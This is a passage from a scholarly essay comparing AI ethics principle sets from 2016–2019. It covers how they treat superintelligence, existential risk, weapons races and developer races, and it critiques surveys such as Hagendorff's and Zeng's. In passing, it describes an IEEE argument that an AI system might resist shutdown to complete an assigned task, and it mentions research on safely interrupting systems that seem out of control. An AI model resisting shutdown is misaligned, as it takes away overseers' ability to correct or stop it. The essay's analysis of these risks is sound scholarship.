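Raso (2024), a law professor at McGill University, argued in *Responsible AI* that the declaration's drafters paid too much attention to the future. Someone worried about superintelligence might make nearly the opposite complaint, that the declaration is short-sighted. Raso thought that even the title, which refers to the "development" of AI, suggested that AI systems had yet to arrive, that their use would come later and the harm later still, and that responsibility for harm could therefore wait. Yet algorithms were already affecting decisions about borders, welfare and policing. One of Raso's examples was the concern that Canadian immigration authorities used facial recognition to undermine the refugee status of people from east Africa.

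Raso linked this emphasis to how the university had produced the text. The consultations seemed to have focused on hypothetical future problems, and the drafting team had no experts from fields long critical of technology, such as disability studies and the study of race. Raso argued that the drafters therefore avoided asking whether some surveillance tools should be illegal.

The 2025 scenarios support Raso's account of the consultations, but the declaration's text is less futuristic than Raso suggests. Clause 6.1 requires developers to design and train AI systems so that they do not "create, reinforce, or reproduce" discrimination, and a system can only reproduce discrimination that already exists. The declaration's glossary also warns that training data can reinforce old ways of organising society that people now contest. Clause 6.1 explicitly covers sexual and ethnic differences, although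 Raso wrote that hierarchies based on race and gender appeared "perfectly acceptable" under the principles.

Raso also connected the declaration's concern for "all sentient beings" with longtermism and with the idea that machines might become sentient. The drafters explained it in terms of animals. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI reviewed other documents, observed that none mentioned the well-being of animals, and presented the wider concern for sentient beings as perhaps one of the declaration's most original features.

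Raso's objection about enforcement is harder to answer. Engineers and lawyers also work under broad ethical principles, but they can lose their licences for violating them. The Montréal Declaration asks everyone involved in AI development to be cautious but gives no one the power to investigate those who are not. Raso proposed assigning people specific duties according to their role in a system, and letting critics challenge the rules while drafters were still writing them. For principle 8, this could mean naming who must run the tests in clause 8.3 and who may stop a release if a system fails them.

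## The sets that left these risks out, and the reasons for doing so

Many issuers wrote only about systems already in use or on sale, unlike the Montréal drafters, who Raso thought looked too far ahead. Few of these issuers explained why they left out superintelligence and catastrophic risk. IBM gave a reason in its principles, and Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute in New York, gave hers in articles. For most of the others, readers can only infer a reason from what the issuer wrote and what kind of body it was.

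### Algorithms in use and products on sale

USACM put its scope in its title, Principles for Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability. FAT/ML, a community of machine-learning researchers named for fairness, accountability and transparency, published Principles for Accountable Algorithms with a similar scope. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines and counted five ethical topics in the FAT/ML set, including accountability, fairness, transparency and explainability. The narrow scope of the two sets is enough to explain why they omit these risks, so the omission doesn't show whether their writers expected superintelligence soon.

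Microsoft, SAP, Sony and the accounting-software company Sage wrote about AI that they made, used or sold, and ITI wrote on behalf of companies like them. None of these companies was selling anything close to AGI, so customers could not have checked a promise about it. Zeng and colleagues found that SAP wrote extensively about safety, collaboration, fairness and privacy but omitted AGI and superintelligence. SAP probably left them out because it had business software in mind, though it may also have thought the subject too far-fetched for a corporate document.

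Lack of space does not explain why these sets left the risks out. Microsoft's list was only 75 words long by Hagendorff's count, but ITI's was 2,272 words, and the Asilomar participants fit all 23 of their principles, including those on these risks, into 646.

Hagendorff also noticed that the most common topics were those where technical fixes existed or seemed possible. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in nearly 80 per cent of the guidelines, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook already offered software for finding or reducing bias. A company could point to such a tool when it promised fairness, but no one had a comparable tool for superintelligence. Hagendorff attributed the omission of AGI to the drafters' background in computer science, not to the lack of a technical fix, but the lack of a fix also fits the company lists well.

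### General calls for safety, and the case of DeepMind

The Partnership on AI and Google asked for safety without singling out very capable systems. This was of some use in 2018, when Zeng and colleagues complained that many AI companies were not taking even ordinary safety seriously. The request could also cover a superintelligent system, but it gave developers no reason to prepare for one.

The Partnership's membership may explain its general wording. Its founders included DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI, and IBM, which soon afterwards denied that AI would ever act independently. Facebook was also a founder, and its head of AI research, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea that intelligent machines would want to dominate people. These companies would have found it hard to agree on a text about AGI, but they could all endorse safety without resolving their differences over it.

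DeepMind's own principles are more puzzling. The company published them in 2017 for its new Ethics & Society unit. At 417 words, they were about as long as OpenAI's 441-word Charter. Both companies wanted to build AGI, but only OpenAI named it in its principles. In Hagendorff's comparison, DeepMind's principles cover six topics, including transparency and the common good, but not safety or cybersecurity.

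DeepMind's leaders knew about the risks. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, signed the Asilomar principles the same year. In 2016 Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher, co-wrote a paper on how operators could safely interrupt a learning system. Crawford and Calo (2016) described the proposal in *Nature* as a "red button" for a system that seemed to be getting out of control.

DeepMind does not appear to have explained the omission. One possible reason is that the new unit was meant to study AI's effects on society while other staff worked on technical safety. Another is that repairing the company's reputation was more urgent, because critics had recently attacked its access to British hospital patients' records. If the first explanation is right, the omission need not have slowed any safety work. But it left outsiders with no public commitment on AGI to hold DeepMind to, whereas OpenAI's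 critics could quote the promise to stop and assist.

### IBM's denial

IBM rejected the premise that AI could realistically become conscious or act independently, which the other companies did not address. Its *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* announced three principles, on the purpose of AI, transparency and skills. The first said that IBM's AI was meant to augment human intelligence, and added that "cognitive systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". IT World Canada's *IBM CEO assures us that AI won’t attain consciousness* reported that the document followed an appearance by the chief executive, Ginni Rometty, on a panel in Davos. This was in January 2017, the same month as the Asilomar conference.

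IBM's denial covers both consciousness and independent agency. Consciousness has little to do with extreme risks, since Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. Independent agency matters more, but its meaning is unclear. If "independent" means that a system chooses its own ultimate goals, IBM could be right and people could still be in danger. In the IEEE committee's argument about self-preservation, a system resists shutdown because this helps it finish a task that people gave it. If "independent" means only that a system can act for long periods without instructions, IBM was making a strong forecast that engineers would never build such a system.

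IBM said its position was based on science as well as principle, but cited no research. It also said that AI systems "will and should" remain within human control, which combines a forecast with a promise. IBM could promise this about its own products, but it had no control over what DeepMind or OpenAI might build. The forecast also comes close to breaching Asilomar principle 19, which Banavar and Rossi of IBM supported.

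IBM had commercial reasons to talk this way. IBM's *Learning to trust AI systems* explained that the company preferred the terms "cognitive computing" and "augmented intelligence". IBM's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* proposed judging success by practical results, such as return on investment and lives saved, instead of by how well a computer imitated a person. A hospital or bank considering such a product would want to hear that it would support the staff and not replace them. This does not show that IBM was insincere. Years later, in IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, Rossi was still describing the company's products as tools for specific purposes.

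### AI Now and present harms

The AI Now reports of 2016, 2017 and 2018 are long studies with lists of recommendations. The organisers of the first chose to cover the social and economic implications of AI "in the Near-Term", a phrase they put in its title. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, placed AI Now's research firmly among work on the immediate effects of current systems.

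That focus brought in subjects that other issuers missed. In Hagendorff's comparison, only the 2018 report discussed AI's hidden costs, such as energy and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. It was also one of two documents to cover whistleblower protection. IEEE's committee on advanced AI had wanted researchers to be able to report unsafe practices in their own laboratories. The same law could protect an employee who exposed a biased hiring program and one who revealed that a system had resisted shutdown, so people worried about either present or future systems could support it.

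AI Now's leaders explained why they concentrated on the present. Baum (2016) quotes Crawford, then also a principal researcher at Microsoft, calling worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This view rests on three arguments: that the risk is speculative, that attention is limited, and that talk of distant danger helps companies.

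### Is the risk too speculative?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, set out the first argument most fully in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). He concluded that AI was not an existential threat in the foreseeable future, and wrote that nothing in AI research pointed towards a machine with the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. He noted that the warnings came mostly from people who had not worked in the field, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, though he acknowledged a few exceptions, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

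Calo also doubted the story of a machine that destroys the Earth while making paperclips. He thought it unlikely that a system would be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. He was more concerned that people might misuse AI, for example to compromise nuclear security, but he saw few ways such an attack could lead to human extinction.

The objection to the paperclip scenario assumes that a system able to plan brilliantly would also see that its goal was foolish. Bostrom argued that it need not, because skill at reaching a goal does not depend on the goal being sensible. A chess program, for example, can become stronger without evaluating whether chess is worth playing. But the example is limited because a chess program knows nothing about the world. In 2017 neither side could point to a system capable enough to test the question.

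Some critics argued that superintelligence was not close. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet. In 2017 Etzioni published three rules for AI, on legal responsibility, disclosure that a system is not human and the protection of confidential information. The rules left out superintelligence, and he is one of the few issuers whose views on it are on record from just before they omitted it.

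Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, denied that anyone could usefully work on the risks of superintelligence yet. He compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before people have landed there. This is a stronger objection than saying that the risk is far off, because early work on an unknown technology may turn out to be useless. However, Orseau's work on interrupting AI systems shows that researchers could at least study simple versions of the problem, though they could not know whether the results would apply to much more capable systems.

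Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers the charge that these risks are speculative with a rule from risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. For commercial flights, Price estimates about one serious accident in 10 million, and he treats that as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. By this standard, anyone who dismisses the danger from AI has to be extremely sure that it is not real.

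Price acknowledges that this rule faces the problem Lin raised about enormous but very unlikely harms, but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His reply depends on trusting experts who disagree, and Calo would not have accepted their figures in 2017. Calo did accept a mild form of the rule, however, writing that if there was even a remote chance of such an outcome, "perhaps we should pay some attention to the issue".

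### Is attention limited?

Calo allowed that the subject deserved some attention, but he thought the best argument against dwelling on it was that time spent on a remote threat is not available for urgent problems. He borrowed a phrase from the information scientist Solon Barocas, who feared an "AI Policy Winter". The phrase plays on "AI winter", the name for past periods when funding for AI collapsed.

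Crawford and Calo had described those urgent problems the year before. Hospitals, courts and lenders were already using AI, but there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. The news organisation ProPublica found that software used by American judges mistakenly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. In Chicago, maps meant to identify people at risk of being involved in shootings made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime. Another program instructed doctors to send home pneumonia patients with asthma, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing more treatment.

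Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study these effects with methods from law, sociology, anthropology and other fields, and funders to invest much more in such work. They complained that thought experiments about killer machines and runaway trolleys had dominated public debate. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested a reason, saying that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about AGI, which makes the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk does not necessarily lie there.

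The argument applies better to research budgets and legislators' time than to lists of principles, which an issuer can easily lengthen by a sentence. Hagendorff found 12 ethical topics in the Asilomar principles and the same number in AI Now's 2018 report, which was about 40 times as long. AI Now's report went into much more depth, but the participants at Asilomar did not have to leave out privacy or fairness to include superintelligence.

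Other researchers denied that the two sets of concerns were separate. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present policy and research, because decisions made now could shape what is possible later. For example, a government that trained inspectors to examine court software would already have some of the staff and legal powers it needed to examine a far more capable system. The two researchers also argued that people worried about the present could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

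Prunkl and Whittlestone went further and questioned the labels. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four separate matters:

- Capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI or much more advanced AI.
- Impacts: whether it is with immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people already understand the problem well or have to speculate.
- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

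A problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. If courts and lenders rely on biased software for decades, this current technology could entrench inequality too deeply for later governments to reverse. Dividing problems into near-term and long-term makes this kind easy to miss because it fits neither group. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) extends the point to human survival by suggesting ways existing AI could affect existential risk from other sources.

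The overlap weakens the case for choosing one side, but a foundation with a single grant must still choose between, for example, an audit of lending software and research on containing advanced systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge a tension between work on extreme effects and work on well-understood ones. A funder could reduce this tension by favouring projects that serve both purposes, such as methods for explaining a system's decisions, although these may not be the best projects for either.

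The argument about attention has also become more moderate. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention AGI and superintelligence receive while existing models urgently need governance. That objection would support giving superintelligence a shorter passage in a set of principles, but not leaving the subject out.

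### Does talk of extreme risk serve companies?

Crawford and Calo warned in 2016 that companies were relatively free to test AI on the public without lasting research into the effects. On this view, companies benefit from anything that draws scrutiny away from such tests. A company that claims its product might one day end the world also advertises how powerful the product is. Critics made the accusation more directly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

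The principle sets of 2016–2019 give little support to the argument that talk of superintelligence was useful to companies. If it was, more of them would be expected to include it. OpenAI did, but Google, Microsoft and SAP left it out, and IBM told customers not to worry about it. Companies may have discovered the advantage later, since the heads of several AI developers signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023.

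Promises about present harms can serve a company's interests too. Hagendorff was among those who suspected companies of using ethics guidelines to ward off regulation, and nearly all of those guidelines covered subjects such as privacy and fairness. Knowing why someone makes a claim also does little to show whether it is true. Even if an oil company exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power to protect its sales, a badly run reactor would still be dangerous.

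*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether warnings about extinction caused the rise in investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and faster development then made more people worry. The paper concedes that companies could distract the public if they spoke abstractly, discussed only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Neither IBM's principles nor OpenAI's Charter fits this description. The Charter says little about current harms but does not dismiss them.

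### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about present problems. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

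Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. Not every experiment included all three questions.

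The headlines about existential risk worked as intended, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. These ratings should have fallen if warnings of this kind distracted people. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

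In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of so many tests would probably appear significant by luck, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. The decrease in the second experiment may well have been chance too, but a small effect on this one measure remains possible.

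Together, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from them that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

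Her caution is justified, because Crawford and Calo had written about researchers, and Calo separately about policymakers and research funding. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, but a parliamentary committee with time for four hearings has to leave something out, even if its members care about all the topics. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas an official might hear about extinction at conferences and from lobbyists for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

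*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes slightly closer to the choice that institutions face, because it surveyed 272 experts who could each pick only three of 24 risks as their greatest concerns for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 and disinformation with 22.1. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6. No single concern dominated, even though the experts had to leave out most of the list. But the survey did not measure how institutions set budgets. To find out whether talk of superintelligence displaced work on present harms, researchers would need records of grants, hearings and regulators' staff time from before and after the subject became prominent, and a way to separate its influence from that of ChatGPT.

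## How many sets covered these risks

Provisions on superintelligence and catastrophic risk were uncommon between 2016 and 2019, but less so than reported in one well-known survey. Of fifteen prominent non-governmental sets of principles, four name AGI or superintelligence, and only the Asilomar principles name existential risk.

### Fifteen sets compared

The table below covers the ten sets introduced at the beginning and five others. Four of the five come from FAT/ML, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. The fifth is the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which a civil-society coalition called The Public Voice issued in October 2018.

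"Named" means the issuer used the term or an unmistakable equivalent. "Implied" means a provision covers the matter on an ordinary reading, but in broader or different words. A general call for safety counts as absent, because most issuers made one. "Capability limits" refers to the capability caution in Asilomar principle 19. IEEE has two rows because its result depends on which part of its report a reader treats as the principles.

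| Set | AGI or superintelligence | Self-improvement | Capability limits | Catastrophic risk | Weapons race | Development race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| IEEE, chapter on advanced AI (2016) | Named | Named | Implied | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| IEEE, general principles only (2017) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
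| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Named | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent | Named |
| Beijing principles (2019, state-backed) | Named | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Montréal Declaration (2018) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| UNI Global Union (2017) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
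| The Public Voice (2018) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| USACM (2017) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| FAT/ML | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ITI (2017) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Google (2018) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| DeepMind (2017) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
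| IBM (2017) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft (2018) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. The Partnership on AI wanted a culture of cooperation among AI scientists and engineers, many of whom worked for competing companies, so it gets "implied" for a development race. A stricter reader would choose "absent". Google promised not to build weapons, and the Université de Montréal reserved the decision to kill for human beings, but neither wrote about competition to acquire weapons. IBM fits none of the three labels well, because it asserted a limit to AI and the column is for issuers that warned against asserting such limits.

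Summaries of the principles are not reliable enough for this kind of comparison. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary puts the arms race among Asilomar's long-term issues, but the Asilomar list itself puts it under "Ethics and Values". The glossary also says the principles urge nations and corporations to avoid military uses of AI that could cause global instability, but Principle 18 is only about avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

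Of the fifteen sets, one names catastrophic or existential risk and four name AGI or superintelligence. Five name at least one of the six subjects, and the count rises to seven if implied references are included. Without the Beijing set, three of fourteen name AGI or superintelligence.

Only the Asilomar participants and IEEE's committee named self-improvement, and the two groups were connected. The committee's two leaders were Richard Mallah, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, and Malo Bourgon, who worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The groups' agreement is therefore weaker evidence of wide concern than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

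The proportions in the table are probably too high for the period as a whole, because the fifteen sets include those best known for discussing superintelligence. Many of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected came from organizations with narrower interests, such as a Finnish bank, a Spanish telephone company and several societies of radiologists.

### A keyword search of 27 sets

Zeng and colleagues concluded that most of their 27 sets, 23 of them non-governmental, did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Their survey included thirteen of the fifteen sets in the table, one in an earlier version. Only three of those thirteen name either subject, even counting IEEE's chapter, so the conclusion looks right, but their method could easily have missed relevant provisions.

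The researchers chose keywords by hand for ten topics. "Humanity" had eleven keywords, including "dignity" and "common good". The AGI/ASI topic (ASI means artificial superintelligence) had three: "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".

They then looked for related words with word2vec, which represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, based on the words that usually appear near it. They measured the similarity of two words with vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each keyword, they ranked other words by this number and added them in order until they reached one with an obviously different meaning. For "fairness", this added words such as "unfair". They counted a set as covering a topic if it contained any of the topic's original or added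 words.

The vectors came from news articles, and in American news "AGI" often stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on tax returns. If the words closest to "AGI" were tax terms, the researchers would have found an irrelevant word immediately and added nothing useful. They gave examples of added words for fairness and collaboration, but not for AGI.

Three keywords are few for a subject that people describe in many ways. The Asilomar participants wrote about "advanced AI", "future AI capabilities" and systems that recursively self-improve, and none of these phrases contains a keyword. Their set matches only because principle 23 contains the word "superintelligence". If the conference had rejected that principle, the search could have classed the Asilomar list as not covering the topic, despite its four other long-term principles.

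The result also depended on how much text the researchers searched. They usually extracted the titles of principles, and added explanatory text where a title was unclear by itself. No keyword appears in the 23 Asilomar titles or the headings of OpenAI's four commitments, so a search of titles alone would have missed both sets.

A keyword search can also overstate the concern expressed in a set of principles. A single mention of superintelligence, made only to dismiss it, would count the same as the IEEE committee's seven pages on the topic.

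Zeng and colleagues did not search those seven pages, because they took only the general principles from IEEE's second draft. Including the chapter would have added at most one set to the total, so "most" would still have been correct. The omission matters more for judging who took the subject seriously, because without the chapter the largest engineering body in the survey seems to have ignored the topic.

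The survey can't show how many sets covered catastrophic risk or races, since neither was among the ten topics.

### Hagendorff's claim about 21 guidelines

In his 2019 preprint, Hagendorff made the much stronger claim that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats", and he called this the most striking omission. Yet his sample included the Asilomar principles, IEEE's 2016 draft, the OpenAI Charter and the Beijing principles.

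In his comparison table, Hagendorff counted an issue if a guideline explicitly discussed it in at least one paragraph. He did not count isolated mentions without further explanation, unless the guideline was so short that it consisted entirely of brief mentions. He gave no separate rule for his remarks on omissions, so this is the fairest one to apply to his claim.

The Asilomar list qualifies under the exception for short guidelines because nearly all its principles are one or two sentences long and principle 21 mentions existential risks. Most of the people the Future of Life Institute interviewed about principle 21 also thought it concerned longer-term risks.

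IEEE's draft doesn't need the exception, because it has a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. Hagendorff evidently meant to assess the whole draft, since he counted 40,915 words, far more than the general principles contain. The OpenAI Charter is short and mainly about AGI. The Beijing principles, at 766 words, call for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

Hagendorff's claim is false. None of the four sets describes a malevolent machine, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on malevolence, and Hagendorff also wrote "or existential threats", which the Asilomar participants had named. He could have defended the narrower claim that few of the guidelines discussed AGI and that existential risk received very little space.

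The sample contained another counterexample from government. The White House's October 2016 report on the future of AI discussed general AI and concluded that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy. Hagendorff may have agreed with that conclusion, but the report had to discuss the danger to reach it.

He could not have noticed the mistake from his comparison table, which has 22 rows for ethical issues but none for AGI or existential risk. The table also has a small sign that he gave IEEE's chapter little weight. He left the 2016 draft unmarked in the row for protecting whistleblowers, although the committee on advanced AI had asked for such protection. He may have overlooked the passage or considered it too brief.

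The 2020 journal version added a 22nd guideline but did not correct the claim. Hagendorff removed the sentence about malevolent AGI and existential threats, but still wrote that "artificial general intelligence is not discussed in the guidelines". The new wording is easier to refute because it covers any discussion of AGI, and the OpenAI Charter mentions AGI in its first sentence.

The new version also distinguished unjustified omissions, such as the political abuse of AI, from justifiable ones. Hagendorff put AGI among the justifiable omissions because it was "purely speculative". But in the next paragraph he acknowledged that significant parts of the AI community considered AGI and its dangers likely, and he suggested that guidelines could discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research. If much of the field expects a danger, its absence so far is a poor reason to leave it out.

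### What "real" experts thought

In both versions, Hagendorff remarks, much as Calo had, that fear of superintelligence is more common among people without technical experience in AI. He writes that "real" experts generally regard strong AI, or AI with the full range of human intelligence, as "rather absurd". His source was Calo, who had acknowledged a few exceptions.

Hagendorff also cited a survey that gives a different picture, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a one-in-two chance of being developed by 2040–2050. Respondents thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the later development of superintelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The survey is open to criticism because fewer than a third of those invited replied, and some of the groups came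 from conferences on AGI and related questions, where such ideas were probably more popular than elsewhere.

Katja Grace and colleagues reduced the second problem by contacting everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 352 researchers who replied gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction. Most did not expect disaster, but people who thought the idea absurd would have answered close to zero. Hagendorff could fairly have said that many specialists were sceptical and some were scornful, but he had no good evidence that this was true of specialists in general.

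His explanation for the supposed silence, that the drafters had backgrounds in computer science, also fits his sample poorly. OpenAI, IEEE's committee and the Beijing academy relied heavily on technical specialists, yet all three wrote about AGI.

### Categories in the larger surveys

Jobin and colleagues drew their categories from the documents rather than starting with a list of keywords. One researcher tagged every relevant passage in the 84 documents, producing 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these 1,180 codes into thirteen categories and merged two of the categories with others, leaving eleven principles.

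None of the eleven principles is about AGI or catastrophic risk. A passage on superintelligence would probably have ended up under a broad heading such as non-maleficence, which includes safety, harm, precaution and prevention. Jobin and colleagues found non-maleficence in 60 documents, a total that would count a company's promise of secure software the same way as a conference's warning of existential risk. The researchers cite the OpenAI Charter mainly on subjects such as the concentration of power, conflicts of interest and benefits to humanity, so readers would hardly learn that it was about AGI.

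Their search ended on 23 April 2019, a month before the Beijing principles appeared, and covered only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study of 36 documents by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University, came closer to the subject. It tracked a principle called "consideration of long term effects", but this could include the effect of automation on jobs in thirty years as well as warnings about superintelligence. The principle's frequency therefore doesn't show how many documents raised either concern. The study placed the principle under professional responsibility, a theme that appeared in 78 per cent of the documents. Long-term effects are therefore not visible in a list of the study's eight main themes.

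Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, give such a list of the eight themes in describing that study. Their own survey is the largest of the group, with 200 documents from 37 countries. They started with two public collections, AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 documents and Zeng's, which had grown to 90. They then removed duplicates and searched the web for more.

Corrêa and colleagues said their much larger survey was motivated partly by points from Hagendorff's work, including his mistaken claim that AI guidelines lacked discussion of AGI safety and existential risk. Yet none of the 17 principles they identified was specifically about either subject. Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* reported that the guidelines lacked emphasis on truthfulness, intellectual property and children's rights. Superintelligence could not appear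 on that list, however rare it was, because the survey ranked only the 17 principles.

A category can also combine largely unrelated subjects. Hagendorff's 2019 table has one row for dual use, military matters and the AI arms race, with marks for seven of the 21 guidelines. The row is unreliable for counting provisions against races, because the Montréal declaration is marked without having any provision on a race, while the OpenAI Charter and the Beijing principles are unmarked even though both have a provision against races.

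The comparison of fifteen sets has a similar weakness, because none of its six columns covers loss of control. The Public Voice wanted any institution that had set up an AI system to shut it down if people could no longer control it. This is one of the firmest commitments on loss of control in the fifteen sets, and it would apply to a superintelligent system as well as to a faulty trading program. The Public Voice still has "absent" in every column, because it did not mention AGI, self-improvement, society-wide harm or a race. With a seventh column for loss of control, its guidelines would count among the sets that named a risk.

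## Weapons races and races between developers

The comparison of fifteen sets of principles has two columns for races because issuers used the word "race" for two different dangers. The Asilomar principles address them separately. Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", concerns lethal autonomous weapons, and principle 5, "Race Avoidance", concerns developers who neglect safety to finish first. Because the titles are so similar, *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) includes a footnote distinguishing the two principles.

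### Provisions on weapons

Principle 18 is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". It concerns competition rather than the weapons themselves, so an army that bought drones able to select their own targets would not clearly violate it unless a rival responded. Dan Weld complained to Conn that the principle had no "operational form". He expected each side in a race to blame the other. For example, one side might make its weapons more accurate, deny that it was racing and tell its rival to relax. Bart Selman agreed that states should avoid such a race but thought it much harder to say whether they could. He saw the principle as mainly useful for giving countries a reason to talk, as they had about atomic and biological weapons.

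Toby Walsh thought the arms race had already begun. He worried about "stupid AI", meaning weapons that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Conn pointed to the $12–15 billion the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget. If Walsh was right, a principle about avoiding a race came too late, and states needed a way to end one.

UNI Global Union's call for a ban is easier to apply, because a single purchase would violate it whatever other countries did. The union also included cyber warfare, but that part of the ban would be harder to enforce, because a state can hide software from inspectors more easily than drones and can describe the people who write it as defenders.

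IEEE's committee on autonomous weapons argued in the 2016 draft that such weapons would lead to a race. Each side's weapons would give the other a reason to acquire faster and more opaque ones, leaving people less time to make decisions. A software update could change the military balance overnight. When opposing weapons met, they might escalate a conflict before any commander understood it. The committee compared this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. It also feared "scalable weapons of mass destruction", because a few people could launch any number of autonomous weapons.

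The committee called it unethical to design autonomous weapons for use against people. It said a weapon aimed at people should need a human operator for its critical functions, and a commander should be present and understand the situation on the ground. It accepted autonomous systems that defend against objects such as incoming missiles. To slow escalation, it suggested limited ammunition, automatic "circuit breakers" and ways for adversaries to communicate. This partly answers Weld, because an engineer can follow the advice without waiting for a rival country to act, though another engineer may take the job. The 2019 edition omits this chapter, as it does the one on advanced AI.

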